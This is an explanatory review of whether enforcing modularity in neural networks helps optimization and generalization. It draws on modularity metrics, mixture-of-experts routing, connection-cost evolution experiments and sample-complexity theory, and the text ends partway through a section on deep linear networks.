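# Does enforced modularity help or hurt neural network optimization and generalization?

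## What modularity means and how it is imposed on a network

An artificial neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each unit multiplies each signal it receives by a weight, adds up the results, and passes on some function of the total. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Optimization concerns how fast and how far the loss falls, while generalization concerns how well the trained network handles inputs from outside its training data.

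In the simplest neural networks, called monolithic or dense, every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next, and every weight takes part in every computation. A modular network instead divides the work among modules, which are parts of the network that interact strongly within themselves and weakly with the rest. Engineers build most complicated things this way, and *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) lists the familiar advantages: faults are easier to locate, people can work on separate parts in parallel, and new functions can be added without redesigning the old ones. These advantages don't imply that a modular network learns faster or generalizes better, which depends a good deal on what "modular" means.

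### Structure and function

Structural modularity is separation in the wiring, with dense connections inside groups of units and few between groups. The usual measure of it comes from the study of social and biological networks, where Mark Newman and Michelle Girvan proposed it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*. They counted the connections (edges) that fall inside groups and subtracted the number that chance would put there. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, write the score as

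Q = Σ_c [ L_c/L − (d_c/2L)² ]

The sum runs over the groups c. L is the number of edges in the whole network, L_c is the number inside group c, and d_c is the number of edge-ends attached to the group's nodes. L_c/L is the share of edges that lie inside the group. The squared term is the expected share if every node kept its number of edges but drew its partners at random, since each end of an edge would then land in the group with probability d_c/2L.

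Two triangles joined by a single edge have seven edges in total, three inside each triangle and one bridge between them. Each triangle has 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 edge-ends. If each triangle is a group, it contributes 3/7 − (7/14)² = 0.179, so Q is 0.357. Moving the node at one end of the bridge into the other group lowers Q to 0.122. Putting all six nodes into one group gives exactly zero, so a high score requires more than one group. Removing the bridge raises Q to 0.5, the maximum for two equal groups. For g equal groups, the maximum is 1 − 1/g.

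A common rule of thumb treats Q values above 0.3 or 0.4 as a sign of real modules. *Quality functions in community detection* (2007) cautions against relying on this rule, because the best attainable Q usually rises with network size and random graphs can score high by chance. The partition with the highest Q can also be the wrong one. Fortunato and Barthélemy's example is a ring of 30 tight clusters of five nodes each, with single edges between neighbouring clusters. The obvious division into 30 clusters scores 0.876, but merging the clusters in pairs scores 0.888.

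A network is functionally modular if disabling one part harms one function and spares another. Neuroscientists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs function A and spares B, and damage to another region does the reverse. The first result alone is weak evidence, since B may be the easier task and survive any damage. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) uses the same test.

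Structural modularity does not guarantee that modules specialize in function, as Béna and Goodman (2021) show in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*. They joined two densely connected halves of 100 units each, gave each half its own handwritten digit, and varied the number of links between the halves. The task required each half to pass the other only whether its digit was odd or even. At Q = 0.35, about the two-triangle value, the halves showed little or no specialization. By the formula for their design, roughly 18% of the possible cross-links remain at that Q. On two of their three measures, specialization began to rise only once fewer than 1% remained.

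A network can also look thoroughly mixed, neuron by neuron, and still divide its work. Saha and colleagues found networks whose neurons could not be usefully divided into groups, yet two computations occupied separate directions in the space of the neurons' joint activity, and disabling the directions for one computation spared the other. Because of such mismatches, some researchers measure both functional and structural modularity. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), for example, calculates one Q for a network's functional organization and another from its weights.

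A part may specialize completely in a class of inputs that people have no word for. The claims that a network has modules, that its modules specialize, and that they match human categories are separate, and evidence for one is often presented as evidence for another.

### Ways of enforcing modules

Some modularity is emergent, meaning that it arises in training although no constraint names the modules. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (2021), for example, compares the weights of networks before and after ordinary training and finds that the trained ones typically fall into clusters more readily. Enforced modularity is the designer's doing. The main methods are these:

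- Fixed wiring leaves out connections between groups from the start. In the block-diagonal layer that *DYAD* (2023) describes, each block of outputs reads only its own block of inputs.
- Routing sends each input to some modules and not to others, as in a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, where a router activates a few of many subnetworks. Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, separate fixed routing, where the designer assigns the modules, from learned routing, and hard routing, where only the chosen modules run, from soft routing, where all of them run and the router weights their outputs.
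- Connection penalties add a charge to the loss. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, give every unit a position in space and charge each connection its length times the size of its weight.
- Restricted gradients control which data train which part. The gradient is the signal that determines how each weight changes, and Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block it selectively, for instance so that images of the digits 0–4 shape one half of a network's internal code and images of 5–9 the other.
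- Separate training builds the modules apart and joins them afterwards. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026), in *Train Separately, Merge Together*, trained experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety independently, then combined them with a small trained router.

These methods constrain different things. Fixed wiring determines which units can communicate but not what each group will do. Gradient routing is nearly the opposite, in that the designer decides what each region should learn, but every region still runs on every input. Penalties are close to emergent modularity, because Liu and colleagues penalize long connections without specifying where the modules should form. A result about one method does not carry over to the others without further argument.

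### What counts as help

A claim that modules help may mean that training reaches a given loss in fewer steps or ends at a lower loss. It may also mean that the network is more accurate on new data of the same kind as the training data, or that it succeeds on new combinations of familiar parts, which is called compositional generalization. Pfeiffer and colleagues give an example of compositional generalization in which nobody has labelled sentences for training a grammatical parser in Guaraní, but a module for the language and a module for parsing can each be trained on other data and then combined. A modular network may have some of these benefits without the others. For example, it may train faster but finish no better, or match a non-modular network on ordinary test data and do better only on new combinations.

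Any comparison of modular and non-modular networks has to hold fixed the number of parameters (the trainable weights), the amount of computation and the training data, because more of any of these tends to improve a network whether or not it has modules. Béna and Goodman (2025) ran a later version of the two-halves experiment in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*. Accuracy rose as they added links between the halves, which they attributed to the additional parameters. A reader who overlooked those parameters could take the result as evidence against modularity.

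Morrison and colleagues' experiment shows how hard the matching is in practice. Their combined model averaged 49.1 across seven test categories, against 47.8 for a single model retrained on the new domains. But the combined model stores five copies of each layer's feed-forward block where the single model stores one, and its mathematics and code experts had an additional stage of training on domain text that the single model skipped. With that stage included, the single model scored 50.5. The experiment can't show that the division into modules raised the score, but it makes a decent case for modules as a way to update a model with less retraining, since a developer can replace one expert and leave the others alone.

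Sometimes no single comparison between a modular and a dense network is fair in every respect. If a router activates two of eight equal experts, the dense network can match the size of either the two active experts or all eight. Matching two gives the modular network four times the storage, while matching all eight gives the dense network four times the computation on each input. Tuning effort also confounds the comparison because, as Amer and Maul point out, modules add new settings to choose (their number, size, and connections).

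Even when a modular network outperforms a well-matched baseline, the cause remains unclear. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) note in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* that researchers often credit the gains of mixture-of-experts systems to specialization, when the systems may just be easier to optimize.

### The basic trade

A constraint shrinks the set of functions that a network can represent. For example, a network might feed 100 inputs into a layer of 100 hidden units and output a weighted sum of those units. If the layer is dense, meaning that every input connects to every hidden unit, it has 100 × 100 = 10,000 weights. If units 1–50 receive only inputs 1–50 and units 51–100 receive only inputs 51–100, the layer is split into two 50-by-50 blocks with 5,000 weights in total. Every split layer is equivalent to a dense layer whose other 5,000 weights are zero, but most dense layers have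 nonzero weights there.

Suppose the target is the sum of one quantity that depends on the first 50 inputs and another that depends on the last 50. The split layer can represent this target as well as the dense layer can, provided each half has enough units for its quantity. The dense layer has 5,000 weights that are useless for this target but still have to be learned from the data, and with a limited, noisy sample, many of them will take values that fit the noise. Statisticians use the term variance for the resulting error.

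The simplest linear case shows roughly how much restricting a unit's inputs can reduce error. If k weights are fitted by least squares to n noisy examples with independent, normally distributed inputs, the expected squared error on new data exceeds the noise variance by k/(n − k − 1) times that variance. With 200 examples, this factor is 100/99, or about 1.01, for a unit that reads all 100 inputs, and 50/149, or about 0.34, for a unit that reads only the 50 relevant ones. With 10,000 examples, the factors are 0.010 and 0.005, and the difference is negligible. *Building Bayesian Neural Networks with Blocks* (2018) makes the same point about nonlinear networks, where a sum of small subnetworks is far more efficient when the target is also a sum.

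Next suppose that the target is the product of inputs 1 and 51, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The split network's output always has the form A + B, where A depends on the first half of the inputs and B on the second. Its outputs for (+,+) and (−,−) must therefore have the same total as its outputs for (+,−) and (−,+), since both totals contain A(+), A(−), B(+) and B(−) once each. The target's totals are 2 and −2. The best the split network can do is output zero every time, which gives an average squared error of 1. This error is bias, so neither more data nor longer training removes it. The dense layer can do the task with two units, which output the positive parts of x₁ + x₅₁ and −(x₁ + x₅₁). Their sum minus 1 is the product.

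The product is an example of an interaction, which *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (2017) defines as a joint influence of several variables that is not additive. According to *Towards Interaction Detection Using Topological Analysis on Neural Networks* (2020), two inputs do not interact if the function can be written as a sum of two terms, each of which leaves out one of the inputs. The split layer forces the function into this form for every pair of inputs in different blocks, but only because the output just adds the blocks' results. If a dense nonlinear layer follows the blocks, the network can form the product there, so a division early in the network may do little harm even when the same division all the way through would prevent the network from representing the product.

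As data accumulate, the reduction in variance from a constraint shrinks toward zero, while the bias it adds stays the same. Mittal and colleagues' models form the same kind of nested series. Given enough capacity, a monolithic network can represent anything that a network with learned routing can, and a network with learned routing can represent anything that a network with modules correctly assigned by its designer can. Adding a constraint therefore cannot improve the best loss that a network could reach in principle, but it can help the network reach that loss with less data, or help training find a good solution that it would otherwise have missed.

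The constraint therefore helps only if it fits the problem. Amer and Maul cite a 1994 argument that modular designs make learning easier because they use prior knowledge to rule out unwanted mappings from inputs to outputs. They also observe that people usually understand the problems they give to neural networks too poorly to divide them up well, which makes it hard to supply that knowledge by hand.

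### Interference and collapse

The other standard argument for modules concerns training. When two tasks share weights, an update that helps one may undo an update that helped the other. *Routing Networks and the Challenges of Modular and Compositional Computation* (Rosenbaum, Cases and colleagues, 2019) calls this interference. For example, if two tasks share one weight w and have losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)², their gradients at w = 0 are −2 and +2. The gradients cancel, so the weight does not change and each task's loss stays at 1. Training on the tasks one after the other is no better, because the weight moves to +1 and then to −1, where the first task's loss is 4. This loss of earlier learning is called catastrophic forgetting. Using a separate weight for each task would bring both losses to zero.

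Separating tasks also limits transfer, in which practice on one task improves another. If 1,000 examples are divided evenly among ten modules that share nothing, each module learns from only 100. Rosenbaum and colleagues therefore treat deciding what to share as a trade-off between transfer and interference. A large dense network can also learn to keep conflicting tasks apart by itself, so interference is a reason to expect some gain from modules but does not guarantee it.

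Learned routing can collapse, meaning that the router sends all the inputs to a few modules and leaves the others unused. This can happen because the router has to choose among modules before they have learned anything, and modules learn only from the inputs they receive. Rosenbaum and colleagues illustrate this with data scattered around two straight lines and a set of modules that can each fit one line. Ideally, each line would get its own module. But the modules all start out random, and the router picks the one that happens to lie nearest the data. That module is trained and improves, which makes it an even better choice the next time. It ends up as a poor compromise between the two lines while the others remain random. This happens even though the router picks the best available module at every step.

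Collapse can also be partial. Mittal and colleagues show a system in which one module never activates and another covers two of the rules that generated the data. A common remedy is load balancing, which pushes the network during training to spread inputs evenly over the modules. This keeps every module in use but doesn't guarantee that each one specializes.

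## Evidence from simulated evolution and from brains

The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made a classic argument for modules in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He imagined two watchmakers whose watches each have 1,000 parts. The first adds parts one at a time, and his unfinished watch falls apart whenever a telephone call interrupts him. The second builds stable groups of ten parts, joins ten groups into a larger one, and joins ten of those into a watch, so an interruption destroys only the group he is assembling. If each step carries a 1% risk of interruption, the first watchmaker needs about 2.3 million steps on average to finish a watch. The second must complete 111 assemblies at about 10.6 steps each, for a total of fewer than 1,200 steps.

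Simon called modular systems like the second watch "nearly decomposable". He argued that evolution would favour them because they can form quickly from stable intermediate stages. His argument does not imply that they work better once formed.

Biologists also argue that a modular organism should adapt more easily to a new environment, a capacity known as evolvability, because a mutation in one module leaves the others unchanged. But natural selection favors traits that help an organism now, and being easy to improve later gives it no immediate advantage.

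### Goals that keep changing

Researchers usually test these ideas by simulating evolution in a population of small networks. A program scores each network on a task, copies the better ones with random mutations, and repeats this for thousands of generations. When the task stays fixed, the resulting networks are usually not modular. According to *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, non-modular solutions are far more numerous than modular ones and usually score higher. Even a population that starts with a modular design soon loses it, because there is almost always some new link between modules that raises fitness.

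In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon found a way to evolve modular networks. They evolved logic circuits and small neural networks, and the neural networks had to detect objects on the left and right halves of an eight-pixel "retina". Networks evolved with the fixed goal of detecting whether both sides had an object were not modular. When the goal alternated between "left and right" and "left or right", the networks developed one module for each side and a small final part that combined the two answers. Kashtan and Alon called this modularly varying goals, because the overall goal changes while its subgoals stay the same. John Wentworth's LessWrong post *Evolution of Modularity* adds that circuits evolved with changing goals reached a given level of performance much faster than circuits with a fixed goal, even though their goal changed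 every 20 generations.

The modular design adapts well to this change because switching goals requires changing only one number. Suppose one unit outputs +1 if there is an object on the left and −1 if there isn't, and a second unit does the same for the right. The output unit adds the two signals and a bias b, and outputs yes if the total is zero or more. With b = −1 it computes "and", because the total reaches zero only if both objects are present. With b = +1 it computes "or", because one object is enough. A tangled network may compute "and" without computing the left and right answers separately, in which case it has no single number that would switch it to "or".

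Some evidence from living organisms also supports this idea. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, compared the networks of chemical reactions in different bacteria and found more modularity in species from more variable environments. This is only a correlation, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

The benefit also extends to some goals the population has never encountered. In the simulations of *Facilitated Variation*, organisms that evolved under modularly varying goals adapted well to new goals if these belonged to the same "language" as the old ones. This resembles compositional generalization, except that the organisms still needed mutations to reach the new goals.

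The effect may not be general. *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* reports that simulated gene networks with alternating targets never evolved greater modularity, whatever the parameters, even when only half of the target's genes alternated. In 2022 a group of alignment researchers tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's retina experiment and got non-modular networks under both fixed and switching goals, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. They suspect that switching repeatedly between the same two goals selects for non-modular networks tuned to that particular switch, and they proposed drawing goals from a large set and never using one twice. They also acknowledge that their program may be unable to find the modular solutions.

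Modules can also evolve without changing goals. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010) attribute them to the need for one set of genes to produce several patterns of activity under different conditions. A new pattern has to arise while the old ones survive, and modules keep the patterns from interfering with each other. Tasks that share weights in a neural network can interfere in a similar way.

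### A price on connections

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalized networks for their connections. They used the same eight-pixel retina, and each network had to indicate, for all 256 possible images, whether there was an object on both sides. Some populations evolved for accuracy alone. Others also faced a penalty equal to the summed squared length of their connections, which affected selection only a quarter of the time so that accuracy remained the stronger pressure. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with 1,000 networks in each population. To test adaptation, they ran further trials until they had 50 perfect networks from each condition, then switched the task.

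| Measure | Accuracy alone | Accuracy and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median modularity, Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs in which the best division into two modules separated left from right inputs | 0% | 56% |
| Median accuracy | 98% | 100% |
| Runs needed to obtain 50 perfect "and" networks | 320 | 110 |
| Median generations to adapt from "and" to "or" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "or" to "and" | 222.5 | 12 |

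The accuracy figures are surprising because a constraint never raises the best attainable score. Clune and colleagues searched for the most accurate network at each combination of cost and modularity, and found both modular and non-modular networks that were perfect. The cost evidently helped with optimization in the strict sense, since it helped evolution find a perfect network by pushing populations out of a region where many of those evolved without it got stuck. They grant that the best non-modular design for a problem is usually thought to beat the best modular one.

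It is less clear that modularity caused these gains. The networks evolved under the connection cost also had fewer connections, and so fewer parameters to tune, which Clune and colleagues offer as one possible reason for their accuracy. They did rule out some other explanations. Replacing the connection cost with a random number brought no such gains, so the benefit didn't come merely from having a second objective. Making connection deletions ten times as likely as additions produced neither sparse nor modular networks.

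The adaptation results need similar care because the connection cost still applied after the question changed, so the two groups differed in selection pressure as well as structure. In *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015) found that a connection cost also produces hierarchy, in which modules contain smaller modules, and that hierarchy improved adaptability even after they controlled for modularity. Some of the apparent benefit of modules may therefore come from other features that a connection cost produces.

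A connection cost can also create modules where the task has none. Clune and colleagues tested a version of the retina task in which the network had to detect whether any four pixels were black, which requires information from the whole retina. The connection cost still raised Q, though less than on the task with two natural halves. A high Q is therefore poor evidence that a network's modules match the parts of its task.

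### Learning without forgetting

In the retina experiments, evolution set every weight, and the weights stayed fixed during a network's lifetime. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, evolved networks that also had to learn during their lifetimes. Each simulated animal met four kinds of food in summer and four others in winter. Half were poisonous, and the animal had to learn which by eating them. Seasons lasted five days and alternated for three years. An animal that forgot the summer foods during the winter had to eat poisonous ones again to relearn which were safe.

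Ellefsen and colleagues evolved networks for performance alone in 100 runs, and in another 100 also penalized the number of connections. The median score was 0.78 without the penalty and 0.94 with it, where 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 corresponds to eating everything or nothing.

A further experiment supports the view that the difference lay in forgetting. Ellefsen and colleagues evolved the populations again, this time scrambling the learned weights at every change of season so that the networks retained nothing they had learned. Both groups then scored 0.91. The networks without a connection cost improved from 0.78, because what they had learned in the other season no longer interfered. The networks with the cost did slightly worse than before, which suggests that they had been using what they retained.

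The evidence that modules prevented the forgetting is weaker. Median Q rose only from 0.20 to 0.25, while the median number of connections fell from 82 to 35.5. Performance correlated with both sparsity and modularity, and Ellefsen and colleagues say they cannot rule out sparsity as the cause. Networks that kept the reward and punishment signals in a separate module from the food inputs did score higher, at 0.87 against 0.80 for the rest. That module appeared in 31% of the runs with the connection cost and 4% of those without it. But it separates learning from acting, rather than summer from winter, which is the division that would most obviously protect old memories.

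Two features of the design also favoured separation. Summer and winter foods arrived on different inputs, so the two tasks were already separated at the input. The networks also had neuromodulation, in which some neurons could turn learning up or down at particular connections. Without neuromodulation, the scores were 0.70 and 0.72, and the connection cost made hardly any difference, because separating two skills does little good if learning goes on throughout the network at once.

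### "What" and "where"

An older dispute involved networks that learned by gradient descent, which is closer to how engineers train networks. It began with Rueckl, Cave and Kosslyn (1989), who asked why visual information follows two main pathways through the cortex, one for identifying objects ("what") and one for locating them ("where"). They trained small networks on 81 images, each showing one of nine patterns in one of nine positions on a 5 × 5 grid. Each network had to report both the pattern and the position.

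Bullinaria (2001), in *Simulating the Evolution of Modular Neural Systems*, reports their finding that networks with separate hidden units for the two tasks learned more easily and formed more efficient internal representations than networks whose hidden units served both. Jacobs, Jordan and Barto (1991) applied an early mixture of experts to the same task. They argued that this arrangement would speed up learning, reduce interference and forgetting, and improve generalization.

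Bullinaria simulated the evolution of networks with 18 hidden units, each of which could feed the "what" outputs, the "where" outputs or both. The allocation of units and the learning rates evolved over many generations, while each network learned its weights from scratch by gradient descent. With squared error as the loss, as in Rueckl and colleagues' study, the shared units almost disappeared and two modules emerged. When Bullinaria changed the loss to cross-entropy, which is better suited to classification, the populations evolved to be completely non-modular and learned clearly better than the modular ones had.

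The update rule in a later paper, Bullinaria, in *The Importance of Neurophysiological Constraints for Modelling the Emergence of Modularity*, suggests why the loss matters so much. For an output o with target t, the change in each incoming weight is proportional to

(t − o) · [(1 − μ) · o(1 − o) + μ]

where μ = 0 gives squared error and μ = 1 gives cross-entropy. Suppose the target is 1 and the output is 0.01, which is badly wrong. Cross-entropy gives a correction of 0.99. Squared error multiplies this by 0.01 × 0.99 and gives about 0.01, a hundred times less. If learning one task happens to push the other task's output to the wrong extreme, squared error can hardly push it back. Separate hidden units would prevent the accident, whereas cross-entropy repairs it. This explanation goes a step beyond Bullinaria's results, but it fits his finding that modules evolved with learning rules prone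 to interference and not with the others.

In *Understanding the Emergence of Modularity in Neural Systems* and the later paper, Bullinaria let the learning rule evolve along with the architecture, which answered the objection that he had picked the rule himself in the 2001 study. Cross-entropy and shared units evolved, and the architecture stayed non-modular from 9 hidden units, close to the minimum for the task, up to 1,000. Bullinaria reports that the structure of a mixture of experts depends on the loss in the same way, once its built-in bias towards modules is removed and everything evolves.

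The what-and-where task has only 81 images, which the networks see again and again, so it measures learning speed but not generalization. Bullinaria therefore also gave his networks pairs of classification tasks on a continuous stream of random points, and scored them on each block of points before they trained on it. Cross-entropy again did better, but the architecture now depended on the tasks. One pair produced shared units, and another usually produced modules. The outcome varied with the number of classes, the complexity of the boundaries between them and the relative difficulty of the two tasks.

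This seems the most useful result of the dispute. The original case for separate pathways rested largely on a weakness of one learning rule, and classifiers and language models now normally use a better one, based on cross-entropy loss. But even with the better rule, modules still had an advantage on some pairs of tasks, in networks that were free to do without them.

### From brains to trained networks

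Brains nevertheless have modules, and the simulations suggest several reasons why. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* divides the explanations into those in which modularity brings an advantage, such as robustness or evolvability, and those in which it is a side effect of something else. Engineers would have a reason to copy modularity only if it brought an advantage that their networks could use.

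One explanation treats modularity as a side effect of keeping wiring short. Axons take up space, use energy and delay signals, and Clune and colleagues cite several studies suggesting that nervous systems keep their total wire length close to the minimum. Bowers and Bullinaria (2005) grew networks from simulated stem cells and, according to Bullinaria, found no sign of modules until they limited the length of connections and placed the outputs for the two tasks far apart. He notes that such results are hard to interpret because the structure that emerges may be the best possible or only the best that short connections allow.

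The same question applies to *Spatially embedded recurrent neural networks reveal widespread links between structural and functional neuroscience findings* (2023), by Jascha Achterberg, Danyal Akarca and colleagues. They trained recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back into the network over time, on a simple task that required remembering a goal and choosing a move towards it. Each unit had a position in three-dimensional space, and the loss penalized long connections, with an adjustment for how easily signals could pass between units through the rest of the network. The trained networks were modular, with units of similar function close together, as in the cortex. This shows that gradient descent can produce brain-like modules when the loss penalizes distance, but not that the modules improved learning. Recurrent networks trained on many tasks can also form clusters of units for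 particular tasks without a distance penalty.

Ordinary artificial networks have no penalty for wiring. A weight between two units takes the same computation wherever they sit in a layer, and a dense layer is a single matrix multiplication, the operation the hardware does best. Engineers often add a small penalty on the size of weights, which loosely resembles a connection cost, but it doesn't depend on length and seldom removes a connection.

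The argument that modularity makes systems easier to evolve applies only partly to gradient descent. Mutations are random, so the more things a mutation disturbs, the less likely it is to be an improvement. Gradient descent calculates a direction for every weight, given the current values of all the others, so it can adjust thousands of interdependent weights together and has much less need for Simon's stable subassemblies. It can still suffer from interference, as the networks trained with squared error did, and modules may help when a network has to learn a second task after the first. But that possible benefit concerns retraining and forgetting, and it gives little reason to expect a lower loss on one fixed set of training data.

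The way mutations change interaction strengths may also favour modularity. *Mutation-rules and the evolution of Modularity* (2013) looks for the origin of modules in the mutation process. A conference abstract, *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, reports that mutations that multiply an interaction by a random number led to modular networks when the goal was modular, while mutations that add a random number did not. Weak links tend to stay weak under multiplication. Multiplying 0.01 by 1.5 gives only 0.015, whereas adding 0.5 gives 0.51. The abstract describes multiplication as the better model of biological mutation. Gradient descent adds its updates, so on this account it lacks one of the pressures that may have made organisms modular.

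Writers on the alignment forums have argued over which of these pressures matters most, partly because a modular network might be easier for people to understand. Wentworth argues that modularity in a system evolves to match modularity in its environment. Animals have separate lungs and guts because the demands of breathing and eating vary independently, while the ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, does a job that hardly ever changes and has few parts with a distinct function. A commenter on his post accepted connection costs as a plausible cause of modularity in the human brain, but gave two reasons to doubt that they are the main cause overall. The first is that bacteria are modular even though their signalling molecules take few resources to make. The second is that a connection cost produces modules only if it is strong enough to matter but not so strong that it removes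 useful links, which seems too delicate a balance to explain something so widespread. Clune and colleagues' simulations count against the second reason, since their results held over a wide range of cost strengths.

Another forum post tried to extend the argument to deep learning, proposing that weight penalties and dropout, which switches off random units during training, make networks modular, and that this modularity is why these methods improve generalization. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a penalty on weights also limits how closely a network can fit noise, which would reduce error on new data whether or not any modules formed.

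The evolutionary biologist Lee Altenberg raises a more general objection, which applies to networks as much as to organisms. He argues that the advantages credited to modularity come from an alignment between the ways an organism can vary and the changes that selection rewards. Modules make that alignment easier to reach but do not guarantee it. The retina experiments were designed to have this alignment, because the new question combined the same two halves in a different way. If the new question had been about patterns that cross the midline, a module for each half would have had no obvious advantage and might have been a hindrance. An engineer who imposes modules to help with later adaptation therefore has to guess which parts of the problem will stay the same.

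## Mathematical analyses of when modules save data

On natural data, it is hard to tell whether an engineer has divided a problem into the right parts, because nobody knows what the right parts are. Theorists therefore invent tasks whose parts they know exactly and calculate how many training examples different networks need, called the sample complexity. The results depend heavily on the theorists' assumptions, and several depend mostly on a single one.

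### Targets that are sums of simple parts

Suppose learning a function of one input takes 10 well-spaced examples. Covering every combination of m inputs at the same spacing takes 10^m examples, or ten billion for ten inputs. But if the function is a sum of ten parts, each depending on a single input, there are only ten curves to learn, and about 100 examples might be enough.

Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, try to make this precise. Their modular network has the form

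ŷ(x) = (1/√K) Σ_j ŷ_j(Û_jᵀx)

The input x has m dimensions. Each matrix Û_j projects x down to b numbers, where b is small, and the module ŷ_j is an ordinary network that receives only those b numbers. The model sums the outputs of K such modules and multiplies the sum by 1/√K, which keeps its size steady as K grows. The target has the same form, with its own true projections and modules.

They analyse a simplified network whose output is a linear function of its parameters, so training becomes a least-squares problem with a known solution. They also have to assume how complicated the target is, and they choose about Ω^(2m) free parameters for a target with m input dimensions. With Ω = 1.57, the value they fitted to their experiments, that is about 90 free parameters for five dimensions and 8,300 for ten.

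The exponential growth is an assumption of the theory, though a reasonable one that is consistent with earlier work on learning general functions. The theorem about modules follows almost immediately from this assumption. Each module receives b numbers instead of m, so b replaces m in the formula and the exponential dependence on m disappears.

Boopathy and colleagues conclude that the sample complexity of a matched modular network is independent of m, which slightly overstates their result. The result holds for a fixed number of parameters p when there are more examples than parameters, and the proof assumes that p is larger than m × b. For a target with one output, the number of examples must therefore grow at least in proportion to m, which is still much slower than exponential growth.

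The linear simplification is a bigger problem because it skips the hardest step. A real modular network has to learn its projections by gradient descent from a random start, whereas least squares computes the best solution directly.

In the sine-wave task, a modular architecture alone did not reduce the amount of data needed. The target is a sum of curves, each made of a few sine waves along one random direction in the input space. Boopathy and colleagues varied the number of dimensions and curves together from 2 to 9 and searched for the number of examples each network needed to reach a set test error. A plain modular network with random initial projections did worse than a monolithic one, even though it matched the structure of the target and had five modules for every curve.

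The gain came from a rule for choosing the initial projections. If a module views the data along the wrong direction, inputs with very different targets will look alike, and the network will need very large weights to fit them. The rule therefore adjusts each projection to minimize

yᵀ K⁻¹ y

Here y is the list of training targets, and K is now a matrix that records how similar each pair of inputs is after the projection. For two inputs with similarity s and targets of 1 and −1, the expression equals 2/(1 − s), which is 20 when s is 0.9 and about 2.2 when s is 0.1. If both targets are 1, it equals 2/(1 + s), which is smaller when the inputs are more similar. Minimizing the expression favours directions along which inputs are similar only if their targets are similar. Boopathy and colleagues repeat the procedure from a new random start for each module, then train the whole network in the usual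 way.

With this start, the modular network needed fewer examples than either alternative and did nearly as well as a network that began with the true directions. They also tried two other tasks. In one, each sine curve depends on the input's distance from a point, which makes the projection nonlinear. In the other, Compositional CIFAR-10, several small photographs are joined into one long list of numbers, and the network must classify each photograph. The version below has six photographs, and no combination of classes in the test set occurs in training.

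| Network | Nonlinear sine waves: test loss | Compositional CIFAR-10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Monolithic | 1.302 | 42.56% |
| Modular, random start | 0.555 | 45.26% |
| Modular, chosen start | 0.393 | 49.90% |

The plain modular network beat the monolithic one on these tasks, so it does not always fail as it did on the original sine waves. But Boopathy and colleagues had also built in more knowledge than is in the theorem. In the photograph task, all 32 modules shared one set of weights, because recognizing the third picture is the same problem as recognizing the first. They also tailored the similarity measure to each task. The number of examples needed still rose with dimension in practice, which they attribute to modular networks being hard to optimize.

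### Why the division has to be exact

A network may fail to use a simple solution even when its inputs make one available. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *On the Specialization of Neural Modules*, study this with data that have two kinds of structure. Their smallest example has eight objects, one for each combination of three features coded as +1 or −1 (large or small, square or circle, red or blue). The input contains the three features and an identity code, which is a list of eight numbers where only the object's own entry is nonzero. The output also has a part that depends on the features and a part that is unique to each object.

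The network can compute the feature outputs from the feature inputs, or it can use the identity code to memorize them for each object. Both methods fit the training data, but only the first generalizes to objects the network has never seen.

A linear module that receives only the features has three weights per output, so three linearly independent examples determine them. Suppose it has learned the right outputs for (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, −1) and (1, −1, 1). The object (1, −1, −1) equals the second plus the third minus the first, so the module's output for it is the same combination of the other three outputs.

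Three distinct objects are independent unless two of them are exact opposites. Of the 56 ways to choose three objects from eight, 24 include an opposite pair (four possible pairs, each with any of the six remaining objects), so three random objects suffice with probability 32/56, or 57%. Four objects fail only if they form two opposite pairs, which happens in 6 of 70 cases, so four suffice with probability 64/70, or 91%. Five objects always suffice, whereas learning the identity outputs takes all eight. The saving grows quickly with the number of features. With 20 features there are over a million objects, but 20 independent examples are enough.

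To find out whether training discovers this shortcut, Jarvis and colleagues use deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinear functions between them. These can represent only linear functions, but they learn in distinct stages, as nonlinear networks often do, and the equations have exact solutions. The data break down into separate patterns of correlation between inputs and outputs, and the network's strength on each pattern at time t is

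π(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δπ₀)) e^(−2λt/τ)]

λ measures how strongly the inputs and outputs in the pattern correlate, δ is the size of the input pattern itself, π₀ is the small initial strength and τ sets the time scale. The strength rises along an S-shaped curve from π₀ to λ/δ, and it rises sooner for larger λ.

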